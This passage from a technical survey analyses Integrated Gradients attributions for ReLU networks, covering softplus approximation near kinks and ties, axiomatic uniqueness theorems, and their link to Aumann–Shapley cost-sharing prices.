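- If g(x) < 0, the exponential grows without bound and the gradient converges to zero, as for an inactive ReLU.
- If g is zero throughout a neighbourhood of x, the softplus slope may settle anywhere between 0 and 1. This does no harm, because it multiplies ∇g_β(x), which converges to zero.
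- If g(x) = 0 but g is not zero throughout a neighbourhood, x lies on a possible kink, and the proof leaves it out of U.

The excluded points have measure zero. Each has a neighbourhood on which g is analytic, and an analytic function that is not zero everywhere vanishes only on a set of measure zero. Countably many of these neighbourhoods cover all the excluded points, and a countable union of sets of measure zero has measure zero.

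At a distance |z| from the kink, the slope of softplus differs from that of ReLU by 1/(1 + exp(β|z|)). For |z| = 0.1, the difference is 0.27 at β = 10 but only 0.00005 at β = 100.

### From gradients to attributions

IG is an integral of gradients, and the integrals of a sequence of functions can fail to converge to the integral of the limit. For example, the second derivative of softplus converges to zero at every z except 0, but the area under it stays 1. The dominated convergence theorem guarantees that the integrals converge to the integral of the limit if the integrands converge at almost every t and a single bound holds for all of them.

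For large enough β, the gradient of F_β has a bound that does not depend on β. By the chain rule, the gradient is a product of the layers' derivatives. The softplus layers have slopes of at most 1, and the analytic layers have bounded derivatives because their inputs stay within a bounded region that is the same for all such β.

Corollary 14 follows. Let γ(t) = x′ + t(x − x′) be the straight path. If the values of t between 0 and 1 for which γ(t) lies in U have total length 1, then

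lim IG(x, x′, F_β) = IG(x, x′, F) as β → ∞

The path may leave U at isolated points but not along a whole segment. In a piecewise-linear network with a fixed baseline, almost no inputs produce ties, so the corollary covers almost all inputs.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn are less careful in the paper's introduction, where they write that IG attributions for networks with ReLU and max "coincide" with those for softplus approximations. The two generally differ at a finite β, and the introduction omits the condition on the path. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) likewise cites a proof that softplus replacement changes first-order attributions (those of single features) only minimally. For IG, this is true away from kinks, but the change can be large when an input lies near a tie.

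### Convergence near a kink

Take max(x1, x2), written as ReLU(x1 − x2) + x2, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0.9). The path is at (t, 0.9t) at time t, so x1 is the larger argument everywhere except at the baseline. The path therefore satisfies the condition of Corollary 14, and IG for the ReLU network is (1, 0). In the softplus network, the argument of the softplus rises from 0 to 0.1, and the attribution to x1 is the average slope over this interval:

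IG₁ = (s_β(0.1) − ln(2)/β)/0.1

The attribution to x1 is about 0.620 for β = 10, 0.931 for β = 100 and 0.993 for β = 1,000. The attributions to x2 are 0.342, 0.062 and 0.006. At β = 10 the two attributions sum to 0.962 instead of 1 because completeness holds for the softplus network, whose output rises by 0.962, from 0.069 at the baseline to 1.031 at the input.

Convergence slows down as the input approaches the diagonal. The table gives the attribution to x1, whose limit is 1 in every row.

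| Input | β = 10 | β = 100 | β = 1,000 | β = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.9) | 0.620 | 0.931 | 0.993 | 0.999 |
| (1, 0.99) | 0.512 | 0.620 | 0.931 | 0.993 |
| (1, 0.999) | 0.501 | 0.512 | 0.620 | 0.931 |

The same numbers recur because the attribution depends only on βd, where d = x1 − x2. When βd is large, the attribution falls short of 1 by about ln(2)/(βd). Getting within 1% of the limit therefore requires a β of about 693 for the first input and 69,300 for the third. When βd is small, the attribution is about 1/2 + βd/8, close to an equal split. A user who raises β from 10 to 100 for the input (1, 0.999) sees the attribution move only from 0.501 to 0.512 and could easily conclude that it has converged.

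For each β, the attributions of the softplus network change continuously with the input, while the attributions of max jump at the diagonal. A uniform limit of continuous functions is continuous, so the attributions cannot converge uniformly across the diagonal, and no single β is large enough for all inputs.

Crossing a kink causes much less error than starting on one. Suppose that the argument of a ReLU changes linearly from p at the baseline to q at the input. Replacing this ReLU by softplus changes its average slope along the path by

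(e_β(q) − e_β(p))/(q − p)

The error in the attributions depends only on the gap between softplus and ReLU at the two ends of the path, because softplus is too steep just before the kink and too flat just after it, and these errors cancel. For ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the argument of ReLU runs from −1 to 1. The gaps at these two points are equal, so softplus gives exactly (1/2, 1/2) for every β. For the input (1, 0.8), the argument ends at 0.8 and ReLU gives x1 an attribution of 0.4444. Softplus with β = 10 differs from this by about 0.00002.

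For max, by contrast, the argument of ReLU starts at p = 0, where the gap between softplus and ReLU is widest. With a zero baseline, every first-layer unit without a bias term also starts there. In a network with one hidden layer, if neither the baseline nor the input is on a kink, the error shrinks exponentially with β instead of in proportion to 1/β.

### Softplus at ties

At the input (1, 1), the path for max runs along the diagonal, which is outside U, so Corollary 14 does not apply. The softplus network still has IG attributions at this input. The table lists them for four networks with baseline (0, 0), based on unpublished hand calculations.

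| Network | Function it computes | IG after softplus replacement, for every β |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x1 − x2) + x2 | max(x1, x2) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| ReLU(ReLU(x1 − x2)) + x2 | max(x1, x2) | (1/3, 2/3) |
| ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(x2 − x1) + x2 | x1 | (1, 0) |
| ReLU(ReLU(x1 − x2)) − ReLU(x2 − x1) + x2 | x1 | (5/6, 1/6) |

In the first network, the input to the softplus is zero along the whole path, so its slope is 1/2. In the second, the inner softplus also has slope 1/2, but it outputs ln(2)/β instead of zero, which gives the outer softplus a slope of 1/(1 + exp(−ln 2)) = 2/3. The attribution to x1 is the product of the two slopes, 1/3, and x2 receives the rest. A larger β brings the inner output closer to zero but makes the outer softplus sharper by the same factor, so the attributions are the same for every β.

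The first two networks compute the same function but receive different attributions, which violates implementation invariance. The second network's attributions also violate symmetry. The last network computes x1, so x2 should receive zero attribution, but it receives 1 − (1/2 + 1/3) = 1/6, which violates the dummy axiom.

The last network also shows that the hypothesis of Corollary 14 cannot be weakened to "IG exists". The network computes x1, which has gradient (1, 0) everywhere, so IG exists at every input and equals (1, 0) at (1, 1). But the softplus attributions at (1, 1) stay at (5/6, 1/6) however large β becomes. The softplus gradients converge to the wrong value on the diagonal, so U must exclude the diagonal even though the function is linear there. U therefore depends on how the network computes its function.

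Further nesting moves the attributions further. With n ReLUs inside one another, the slopes are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on up to n/(n + 1), and their product is 1/(n + 1). For max written with nine nested ReLUs, x1 receives 1/10 and x2 receives 9/10. The attributions can even leave the range from 0 to 1. With z = x1 − x2, the expression

ReLU(z) + 27·(ReLU(z) − ReLU(ReLU(z)))

equals ReLU(z), because the bracket is always zero. After softplus replacement its slope at z = 0 is 1/2 + 27·(1/2 − 1/3) = 5, so adding x2 gives max the attributions (5, −4).

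For a network with a single hidden layer of ReLUs, the softplus limit of the gradient depends only on the function the network computes. At a point where some units receive zero, we can take a small step in a direction that changes the input of each of them, and an equal step in the opposite direction. Each of these units is active on one side and inactive on the other, so averaging the gradients on the two sides gives it slope 1/2, as softplus does. Those gradients depend only on the function, so the softplus limit does too. The formula with which Bertoin and colleagues give ReLU an arbitrary slope at zero therefore no longer does so when softplus replaces ReLU. It relies on ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, and softplus satisfies the same identity exactly.

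Replacing ReLU by softplus causes these failures, since IG satisfies all these axioms on smooth networks. Two ReLU networks that compute the same function become softplus networks that compute slightly different ones. Away from ties, the effect on the attributions disappears as β grows. For the last network in the table at the input (1, 0.9), the attribution to x2 is about 0.036 at β = 100 and about 0.0036 at β = 1,000.

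Smoothing the whole function avoids the dependence on how the network is built. Myana and colleagues extend their results to ReLU networks by averaging the network's output over Gaussian noise added to the input. This average depends only on the function's values, so two networks that compute the same function still do so after smoothing. The function x1 stays x1 and keeps the attributions (1, 0), while max receives (1/2, 1/2) at (1, 1) by symmetry, no matter how many ReLUs are nested inside it. Their theorem then applies to the smoothed network at every noise level above zero, but it does not cover the original network.

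### How often ties occur in practice

Even with a zero baseline, equal feature values rarely produce a tie in a fully connected layer. For a unit to receive x1 − x2 or a multiple of it, its weights on the two features must be exactly opposite, such as 1 and −1, and training is unlikely to produce such weights.

Dead units produce exact zeros far more easily, but these zeros are harmless. A dead unit receives a negative number for every input in the data, so it always outputs zero. If a later ReLU receives signals only from dead units and has no constant term, its argument is zero throughout a region. This is the third case in the proof of Theorem 13, so the region belongs to U. After softplus replaces ReLU, the later unit may have slope 1/2, but the dead units before it have slopes close to zero. For example, a dead unit that receives −1 has slope 0.00005 at β = 10. The same reasoning applies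 to a max-pooling window in which all the preceding ReLUs are inactive.

Max pooling over a constant image patch produces real ties, because changing one pixel breaks the equality. Boustany (2024), in *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff*, notes that equal values within a pooling window are common at the edges of objects and on flat surfaces. He compares two programs for the maximum of four numbers. When all four are equal, one returns the derivatives (1, 0, 0, 0) and the other returns 1/4 for each.

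Boustany also multiplies the constant patch (1.4, 1.4, 1.4, 1.4) by a number t and differentiates the maximum with respect to t. As t runs from 0 to 1, the scaled patch follows the IG path from a zero baseline, and its four values stay tied. The two programs agree at every t he tests, up to a rounding error of about 0.00000006. This agreement is a case of completeness, because the derivative with respect to t sums the contributions of all four values and so doesn't depend on how each program divides the credit among them.

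The available frequencies were measured on gradients with respect to weights. Boustany drew 1,000 random sets of weights for VGG11, a convolutional network, and compared the two pooling rules on CIFAR10. The gradients differed by more than his threshold for rounding effects in 46.67% of the mini-batches (the groups of examples used in one training step) in 32-bit arithmetic, in all of them in 16-bit, and in none in 64-bit. In the MNIST experiment of Bertoin and colleagues, changing the slope of ReLU at zero affected only 0.0002% of the mini-batches in 32-bit arithmetic. The two experiments used different networks and criteria, but the gap suggests that equal arguments to a max are much more common than exact zeros at a ReLU.

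These figures probably miss many of the ties that matter for attribution. On a constant patch, every position in the pooling window has the same pixel values, so the gradient for the first layer's weights is the same whichever position the program selects. The gradient for the pixels depends on the selection, because each position covers different pixels. Constant patches may therefore cause ties in IG even though no differences appeared in 64-bit arithmetic, since equal pixels stay equal at any precision.

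What softplus replacement does to such a patch depends on whether it includes the pooling layers. Libraries implement max pooling as a separate operation that, as Boustany notes, passes the gradient to the first of the tied positions. Swapping only the activation functions leaves this rule in place. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn instead rewrite every max with ReLUs first. Softplus then turns max(a, b) into

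s_β(a − b) + b = ln(exp(βa) + exp(βb))/β

Applying this formula repeatedly to k numbers gives the logarithm of the sum of the k exponentials, divided by β, whatever the order of comparison. If the k numbers are equal, the slope with respect to each is 1/k, so every position in a 2 × 2 window over a constant patch receives a quarter of the credit for every β. The choice between the two treatments moves credit only among neighbouring positions. This shifts credit by a pixel or two in the first pooling layer, but the shift can be larger in later layers, where each position covers more of the image.

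## Uniqueness theorems for Integrated Gradients on ReLU networks

A uniqueness theorem shows that only one attribution method satisfies a given list of axioms on a given class of functions. If such a theorem holds for IG, anyone who accepts the axioms has to accept IG.

The theorem depends on the class of functions as well as the axioms. For example, a method for two features could start from the IG attributions and, whenever the path crosses a kink that involves both features, move credit from x2 to x1 equal to 0.2 times the jump in the slope with respect to x1. This method equals IG on smooth functions because they have no kinks. For ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the slope jumps from 0 to 1, so the attributions are (0.7, 0.3) instead of (0.5, 0.5). The method still satisfies completeness, linearity and dummy. A uniqueness theorem for smooth functions therefore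 does not carry over to ReLU networks without a further axiom that connects the two classes.

### From cost sharing to networks

The first uniqueness claim for IG came from economics. In a cost-sharing problem, F(x) is the cost of meeting the demands x1, …, xn of several agents, and a method divides this cost among them. Eric Friedman published the central theorem in 2004. As Lundstrom and colleagues restate it, it covers cost functions that have a continuous gradient, equal zero when there is no demand, and never fall when a demand rises. The baseline is zero demand, and no agent may receive a negative share. Under these conditions, a method satisfies completeness, linearity and dummy exactly when it is an average of monotone path methods. A path is monotone if no feature reverses direction between the baseline and the input.

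Sundararajan and colleagues applied this result to networks. They state in Proposition 2 that path methods are the only methods that always satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. They cite Friedman for the proof and note that cost sharing is the attribution problem with the baseline fixed at zero. In Theorem 1, they add that IG is the only path method that satisfies symmetry.

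Networks do not meet Friedman's conditions, because a network's output can decrease when a feature increases, its gradient can be undefined at some points, and its attributions can be negative.

### A path that turns back

Lundstrom and colleagues show with a simple product that Proposition 2 fails if "path methods" means averages of monotone path methods, as in Friedman's theorem. Let F(x1, x2) = x1·x2, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0), and let the path take a detour through (0, 1) and (1, 1):

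- From (0, 0) to (0, 1), only x2 changes. The slope in x2 equals x1, which is 0, so x2 receives nothing.
- From (0, 1) to (1, 1), x1 rises by 1 and the slope in x1 is 1, so x1 receives 1.
- From (1, 1) to (1, 0), x2 falls by 1 and the slope in x2 is 1, so x2 receives −1.

The attributions are (1, −1). They sum to zero, which is the change in output, and the method satisfies all four axioms because every path method does. But a monotone path from (0, 0) to (1, 0) must keep x2 at zero, so it gives attributions of (0, 0), and so does any average of such paths.

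Kinks do not cause this failure, since x1·x2 is a polynomial. Cost sharing rules out such detours by banning negative shares, but this ban was not carried over to networks.

The axioms might still single out averages over all paths, monotone or not. Lundstrom and colleagues conjecture this for paths of bounded length. Without a bound, the average may not exist. For x1·x2 at the input (1, 1), a path that circles the unit square n times clockwise before following the diagonal gives the attributions (0.5 + n, 0.5 − n), so an average over paths with ever more circuits can fail to converge.

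### Why symmetry does not force a straight path

The claim that symmetry singles out IG fails for a different reason. Symmetry applies only when two interchangeable features have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. As Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, prove, the two features must then stay equal along the whole path, if the path is smooth and strictly monotone. For all other inputs, symmetry does not restrict the path. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give an example for two features between 0 and 1:

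γᵢ(t) = x′ᵢ + (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · t^((xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²)

If both features change by the same amount, the exponents are equal and the path is a straight line; otherwise it curves. For x1·x2 with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1/2), the path is at (t, t^(1/4)/2) at time t. The attribution to x1 is the integral of t^(1/4)/2 from 0 to 1, which is 0.4, and x2 receives the remaining 0.1. IG gives 0.25 to each. The curved path method still satisfies symmetry and the four axioms of Proposition 2.

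Lerma and Lucas call their counterexample artificial and would keep straight lines unless there is a justification for using other paths. Some methods use other paths. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) adapts the path to the network to reduce noise, and includes a proof that symmetric features receive equal attributions if their values stay equal along the path. Because the path depends on the network, linearity is no longer guaranteed.

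A stronger symmetry axiom does not solve the problem. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider requiring that swapping two interchangeable features, in both the input and the baseline, also swaps their attributions. A method can meet this requirement by using the straight-line path for every baseline and input except one pair and its mirror image, where it uses a path with a corner.

### Function classes and non-decreasing positivity

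To repair the claims, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn define two classes of functions on a box of possible inputs. F₁ contains the analytic functions, and F₂ contains the finite networks that alternate analytic layers with ReLU layers, including max(x1, x2) and ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1).

They also use an axiom from the 2022 paper, non-decreasing positivity, which restores the ban on negative shares where it makes sense. A function is non-decreasing from x′ to x if it never falls along any monotone path from x′ to x. The axiom then requires all attributions to be zero or positive, because a negative share is unjustified when moving features from the baseline towards the input never lowers the output. The detour through (0, 1) and (1, 1) violates this axiom, since x2 receives −1 even though x1·x2 stays at zero along the direct route from (0, 0) to (1, 0).

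Theorem 5 states that, for analytic functions, a method satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and non-decreasing positivity exactly when it is an average of monotone path methods. The proof reduces the problem to one where Friedman's theorem applies. It shifts and reflects the features so that the baseline is zero and the input is positive, and subtracts the constant F(x′). It then adds a linear function c₁·x₁ + … + cₙ·xₙ steep enough to make the sum non-decreasing. Friedman's theorem gives the form of the attributions for the sum. Dummy and completeness fix the attributions of the linear function at cᵢ·xᵢ, which can then be subtracted by linearity.

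Theorem 7 extends this result to F₂. For networks, the method uses the same average of paths as for analytic functions, provided that almost all of these paths spend almost no time where the network is not analytic.

### Affine scale invariance

IG and the Shapley value are both averages of monotone path methods, so further axioms are needed to single out IG.

Affine scale invariance says that the units of measurement should not matter. If an engineer converts a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius and adjusts the network to match, the attributions should stay the same. With T for the conversion, the axiom reads

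A(x, x′, F) = A(T(x), T(x′), F ∘ T⁻¹)

The curved path method fails this test. Measuring x2 in units half as large turns the input (1, 1/2) into (1, 1) and the function x1·x2 into x1·x2/2. The path is then straight, so the attributions change from (0.4, 0.1) to (0.25, 0.25).

A path method that satisfies affine scale invariance takes its path from (0, …, 0) to (1, …, 1) and stretches it to fit any other baseline and input. On that original path, all features start at the same value and end at the same value, so symmetry applies to every pair of them. This is the idea behind Theorem 8, by which IG is the only monotone path method that satisfies symmetry and affine scale invariance.

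The proof uses a function with kinks. Suppose that on this path γ1 is larger than γ2 between two moments at which they are equal, first at the value a and then at b. Consider the function

F(x) = ReLU(x1·x2 − a²) − ReLU(x1·x2 − b²) + a²

The function equals x1·x2 when the product lies between a² and b², and is constant otherwise, so only the part of the path between the two moments contributes. The attribution to x1 is the integral of γ2 with respect to γ1. It is smaller than the integral of γ1 with respect to γ1, which is (b² − a²)/2. Similarly, the attribution to x2 is larger than (b² − a²)/2. The function is symmetric but the attributions differ, so the path violates symmetry unless γ1 and γ2 are equal throughout.

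Sundararajan and colleagues used a similar test function in 2017, but their definition gives it two different values where one feature is below a and the other above b. The ReLU version avoids this. Because the inequality is strict, replacing both ReLUs with sufficiently sharp softplus functions also gives the same contradiction and makes the test function analytic.

### Proportionality and symmetric monotonicity

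Proportionality requires that if a function depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, the attributions must be proportional to the feature values. The axiom comes from cost sharing. If the return on a joint investment depends only on the total invested, each investor should receive a share proportional to their investment.

At the input (1, 0.8), the function ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) outputs 0.8. IG gives 0.444 to x1 and 0.356 to x2, the same 1 to 0.8 ratio as the inputs, while the Shapley value gives 0.4 to each. Neither feature alone raises the output above zero, so whichever feature changes last gets credit for the full 0.8, and averaging over the two orders splits this equally.

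Together with affine scale invariance, proportionality also covers functions of a weighted sum. In the toy loan network ReLU(−1.7·age + income + 3), age rises by 10 and income by 20, so the weighted changes are −17 and 20. These sum to 3, but the score rises by only 2. Multiplying both changes by 2/3 gives −11.33 and 13.33, the same values as exact integration.

IG is the only method that satisfies linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity and proportionality (Theorem 9). Mukund Sundararajan and Amir Najmi made a similar claim in 2020 without the positivity axiom. They argued that linearity and affine scale invariance reduce any attribution problem to the difference between two cost-sharing problems. Lundstrom and colleagues refute this with a single-feature method that reverses the sign of the change in output, A = F(x′) − F(x). It satisfies both axioms,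 but it gives −1 for F(x) = x with baseline x′ = 0 and input x = 1, and a cost share cannot be negative.

Symmetric monotonicity limits how the attributions of two features, possibly in different functions, can differ given their slopes. The attribution per unit of feature i is Aᵢ/(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). If the slope of F in feature i is nowhere greater than the slope of G in feature j, then the attribution per unit of i in F must not exceed that of j in G. A feature with the same value in the input and the baseline must receive zero attribution.

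If the two slopes are equal everywhere, the attributions per unit must also be equal. This determines how to divide a product, as an example with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 3) shows:

1. The function x1³ depends only on x1, so dummy and completeness give x1 the full output of 8, or 4 per unit. The slope in x1 is 3·x1².
2. The function 3·x1²·x2 has the same slope, 3·x1², in x2. So x2 must also receive 4 per unit, which is 12 of the total output of 36. Completeness gives the other 24 to x1.
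3. By linearity, x1²·x2 gives 8 to x1 and 4 to x2, exactly as IG does. The Shapley value gives 6 to each and so violates the axiom.

The proof of Theorem 10 uses this kind of step to cover all products of powers. It then approximates the slopes of other analytic functions by polynomials, and concludes that IG is the only method on F₁ that satisfies completeness, dummy, linearity and symmetric monotonicity. (Theorem 12 instead assumes the rule for dividing products from the start.)

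Theorem 11 extends Theorem 10 to networks, in two versions. The table lists what each theorem for F₂ assumes.

| Assumption | Theorem 7 | Theorem 8 | Theorem 9 | Theorem 11 (i) | Theorem 11 (ii) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linearity | yes | – | yes | yes | yes |
| Completeness | yes | – | yes | yes | yes |
| Dummy | yes | – | – | yes | yes |
| Non-decreasing positivity | yes | – | yes | yes | – |
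| Monotone path method | – | yes | – | – | – |
| Symmetry | – | yes | – | – | – |
| Affine scale invariance | – | yes | yes | – | – |
| Proportionality | – | – | yes | – | – |
| Symmetric monotonicity | – | – | – | for analytic functions | with difference quotients |
| Result | average of monotone path methods | IG | IG | IG | IG |

Theorem 8 does not list the first four axioms because every monotone path method satisfies them anyway.

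### Squeezing a network between analytic functions

Theorems 7, 9 and 11 all use the same argument to get from analytic functions to networks. Suppose that a method A satisfies the axioms and equals IG on analytic functions. Let F be a network and i a feature whose value rises from baseline to input. The argument approximates F by analytic functions with smaller slopes, and then by analytic functions with larger slopes:

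1. Let f be the slope of F in feature i wherever F is analytic. At the remaining points, which have measure zero, set f to −L, where L is a bound on the slopes of F. By a theorem of Baire, there is an increasing sequence of continuous functions that converges to f.
2. By the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, polynomials can approximate each of these continuous functions as closely as desired. Lowering the polynomials slightly gives a sequence f₁, f₂, … that stays below f and converges to it.
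3. Integrating fₘ in the direction of feature i gives a polynomial Fₘ whose slope in that feature is fₘ. Since fₘ is smaller than the slope of F, the difference F − Fₘ never falls as feature i rises.
4. The difference may still fall when other features change. Adding a steep enough linear function of the other features prevents this. Feature i receives nothing from the added function, because it does not depend on i.
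5. The resulting function is non-decreasing, so by positivity and linearity Aᵢ(F) ≥ Aᵢ(Fₘ). Since Fₘ is analytic, Aᵢ(Fₘ) = IGᵢ(Fₘ).
6. The slopes fₘ converge to the slope of F at almost every point of the path and have a common bound. By the dominated convergence theorem, IGᵢ(Fₘ) converges to IGᵢ(F), so Aᵢ(F) ≥ IGᵢ(F).
7. Repeating the argument with polynomials that approach the slope from above gives Aᵢ(F) ≤ IGᵢ(F). The two must therefore be equal.

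For Theorem 7, the average over the method's paths takes the place of IG in the last three steps.

The same argument gives numerical bounds for ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) at the input (1, 1). Softplus must be adjusted before it can serve as a bound, because its slope is larger than ReLU's before the kink and smaller after it. Shifting a softplus with β = 100 to the right by 0.1 and subtracting 0.00005 from its slope gives a function whose slope is below ReLU's on both sides of the kink. IG attributes 0.44995 to x1 for this function. Shifting the softplus to the left by 0.1 and adding 0.00005 to its slope gives a function whose slope is above ReLU's on both sides, and IG attributes 0.55005 to x1. Any method that satisfies the axioms must give x1 a value between these two numbers. A sharper softplus with a smaller shift narrows the range towards 1/2.

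The method that shifts credit at kinks assigns 0.7 to x1, which is outside this range. It therefore violates non-decreasing positivity, the axiom that connects networks to analytic functions.

Symmetric monotonicity needs a new formulation before it can apply to networks directly. The original condition compares partial derivatives at every point of the box between baseline and input, and a network with a kink in that box lacks some of them. Version (i) of Theorem 11 keeps the original axiom for analytic functions and relies on positivity for networks. Version (ii) replaces the derivatives by difference quotients. At every point y, for all sufficiently small changes z, it compares

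(F(y with yᵢ + z) − F(y))/z ≤ (G(y with yⱼ + z) − G(y))/z

These quotients exist at kinks. For ReLU at zero, the quotient is 1 if z is positive and 0 if z is negative. Version (ii) does not need a separate positivity axiom, because comparing a non-decreasing function with the zero function shows that its attributions cannot be negative.

### How convincing the axioms are

The Shapley value satisfies all but one of the assumptions in each of Theorems 8, 9 and 11. Whether the theorems are a good reason to prefer IG depends on the assumptions that the Shapley value violates.

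Theorem 8 assumes that the method uses a single path, which excludes the Shapley value because it averages over n! paths. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn justify the assumption by the amount of computation this averaging requires. That is a practical reason to choose IG, but it does not show that the Shapley value divides credit wrongly.

Theorem 9 uses the proportionality axiom. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that this axiom seems at first glance more sensible for cost sharing than for machine learning. It fits when all features contribute the same kind of thing, as investors contribute dollars. For ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) at (1, 0.8), splitting the output equally between the two features is also reasonable, because the output stays at zero unless both change.

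Theorem 11 uses symmetric monotonicity, which seems easier to defend for networks because it ties a feature's credit to how strongly the output responds to that feature. But the axiom depends on slopes everywhere in the box, and someone who cares only about the effect of switching features from baseline to input has no obvious reason to accept it.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that a single best attribution method exists. They point out that no cost-sharing method can have all desirable properties, and they suggest using the axioms to identify settings where IG is preferable.

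### Where the theorems apply

Theorems 8, 9 and 11 cover only combinations of network, baseline and input for which IG exists. For Theorem 11, even this condition is slightly too weak. Take three features, baseline (0, 0, 0), input (1, 1, 1) and the function

F(x) = max(0, min(x1 − x2, x2 − x3))

F is positive only where x1 > x2 > x3. Changing a single feature from a point on the diagonal leaves the output at zero, so all partial derivatives exist and are zero there, and IG is (0, 0, 0). Another method averages the gradient over small, normally distributed noise around the path and takes the limit as the noise shrinks to zero. An unpublished hand calculation gives (1/12, 0, −1/12) for this method. It also equals IG on analytic functions and satisfies the axioms of Theorem 11, so IG is not the only method with these two properties here.

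The gap arises because the 2025 proofs of Theorems 9 and 11 assume that the slopes of the approximating functions converge wherever F has a partial derivative, but the construction in the 2022 paper guarantees this only where F is analytic. Requiring the path to run through points where F is analytic almost all the time, as Theorem 7 does, closes the gap. In practice the gap should rarely matter, because it arises only when several kinks meet along the entire path.

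Ties are the more common exception. For max(x1, x2) at the input (1, 1), IG does not exist, so the theorems do not determine the attributions. The squeezing argument leaves them undetermined because the function's slope in x1 jumps from 0 to 1 across the diagonal. On the diagonal itself, an analytic function with smaller slopes can have a slope of at most 0 in x1, and one with larger slopes must have a slope of at least 1. However close the approximations are, they show only that x1's attribution is between 0 and 1.

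This excludes attributions such as (5, −4), and symmetry then leaves only (1/2, 1/2) for max. Networks generally lack this symmetry, so choosing among the remaining attributions at a tie requires axioms for functions with kinks on the path. Economists have studied such axioms for piecewise-linear cost functions.

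## Aumann–Shapley prices for piecewise-linear cost functions

Economists often state a cost-sharing method as a set of prices. Suppose that a firm makes quantities a = (a1, …, an) at a total cost of F(a), and that making nothing costs nothing. A price mechanism sets a price per unit for each good so that revenue equals cost. The Aumann–Shapley price of good j is

pⱼ(F, a) = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xⱼ (ta) dt

*An Application of the Aumann-Shapley Prices for Cost Allocation in Transportation Problems* (Samet, Tauman and Zang, 1984) explains the formula by imagining that production grows from zero to a, with the goods always in the same proportions. Each good's price is the average of its marginal cost along this path. The formula comes from Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley's 1974 theory of games with infinitely many tiny players. An early application set telephone rates at Cornell University.

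Multiplying each input's Aumann–Shapley price by its quantity gives its IG attribution with a zero baseline, as Sarpong and Commey point out for differentiable cost functions. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) treated the formula as an attribution method six years before Sundararajan and colleagues proposed IG.

| Cost sharing | Attribution |
|---|---|
| Quantity aⱼ of good j | Value of feature j |
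| Zero production | Baseline |
| Cost F(a) | Network output, minus the output at the baseline |
| Price pⱼ | Attribution per unit of feature j |
| Revenue aⱼ·pⱼ from good j | Attribution of feature j |
| Revenue equals cost | Completeness |
| Prices do not depend on the units of measurement | Affine scale invariance |
| Goods that affect cost only through their sum have equal prices | Proportionality |
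| Prices are not negative if cost never falls | Non-decreasing positivity |

For a baseline other than zero, the shift and reflection from the proof of Theorem 5 turn the baseline into zero production.

### Kinks that the path crosses

Economists encountered the kink problem early because many cost functions come from solving an optimisation problem. Samet and colleagues study transportation problems, in which a planner ships a good from several origins to several destinations as cheaply as possible. The minimal cost is a piecewise-linear function of the demands, with a kink wherever the cheapest plan changes.

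In their example, two origins hold 20 units each and two destinations need 20 units each. Shipping a unit from the first origin costs 10 to destination 1 and 15 to destination 2. Shipping it from the second origin costs 1,000 and 1,500, respectively. The cheapest plan supplies destination 2 from the first origin and destination 1 from the second, for a total of 20,300. If each destination paid for its own shipments, destination 1 would pay 20,000 and destination 2 only 300, although destination 1 is cheaper to reach from either origin. Charging the marginal costs at the final quantities, 1,000 and 1,005 per unit, would bring in 40,100, almost twice the total cost.

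As long as destination 2 needs at most 20 units, the minimal cost is

10·x1 + 15·x2 + 990·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 20)

This cost function has the same kind of kink as ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1). The path from (0, 0) to (20, 20) crosses the kink halfway, where the gradient changes from (10, 15) to (1000, 1005). Averaging the two gradients gives Aumann–Shapley prices of 505 and 510, so the destinations pay 10,100 and 10,200 for 20 units each. Samet and colleagues compute the prices by finding the points where the gradient changes and weighting each gradient by the length of its segment. ExactLine does the same for neural networks.

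Their uniqueness theorem covers continuous functions that are zero at the origin and consist of finitely many continuously differentiable pieces. The pieces must meet on hyperplanes of the form

λ1·x1 + … + λn·xn = α

where no λ is negative and at least one is positive. If all quantities are positive, the left-hand side rises steadily along the path from zero to a, so the path crosses each hyperplane at most once. The Aumann–Shapley formula therefore always exists on this class. Samet and colleagues prove that it is the only price mechanism on the class that satisfies cost sharing, additivity, positivity, consistency and rescaling. These are essentially the axioms of Theorem 9 for networks. The same result holds if the class contains only the piecewise-linear functions, or only those that generalised transportation problems generate.

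The condition on λ excludes max(x1, x2), whose kink x1 − x2 = 0 has coefficients 1 and −1. Samet and colleagues give this function at (1, 1) as a case where the formula cannot be applied. Trained networks have weights of both signs, so most of them are excluded too, even when the path produces no tie. The condition also helps in the uniqueness proof, which bounds F above and below by polynomials so that the gap between F and each polynomial never shrinks when any quantity rises. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn construct their bounds for one feature at a time, so they do not need the condition.

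### Small steps and the order in which they arrive

A natural way to extend the formula to ties is to go back to the Shapley value. We can divide the change in each feature into many small steps, put all the steps in random order and credit each step with the change in output it causes. As the steps become smaller, the path approaches the straight line. For smooth functions, the average attributions then approach IG, however we divide the features. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) uses this fact to explain neural operators, networks that take a whole function, such as a temperature field, as input. Because Shapley values approach the same limit as the grids become finer, the method can train its explainer on grids of several resolutions.

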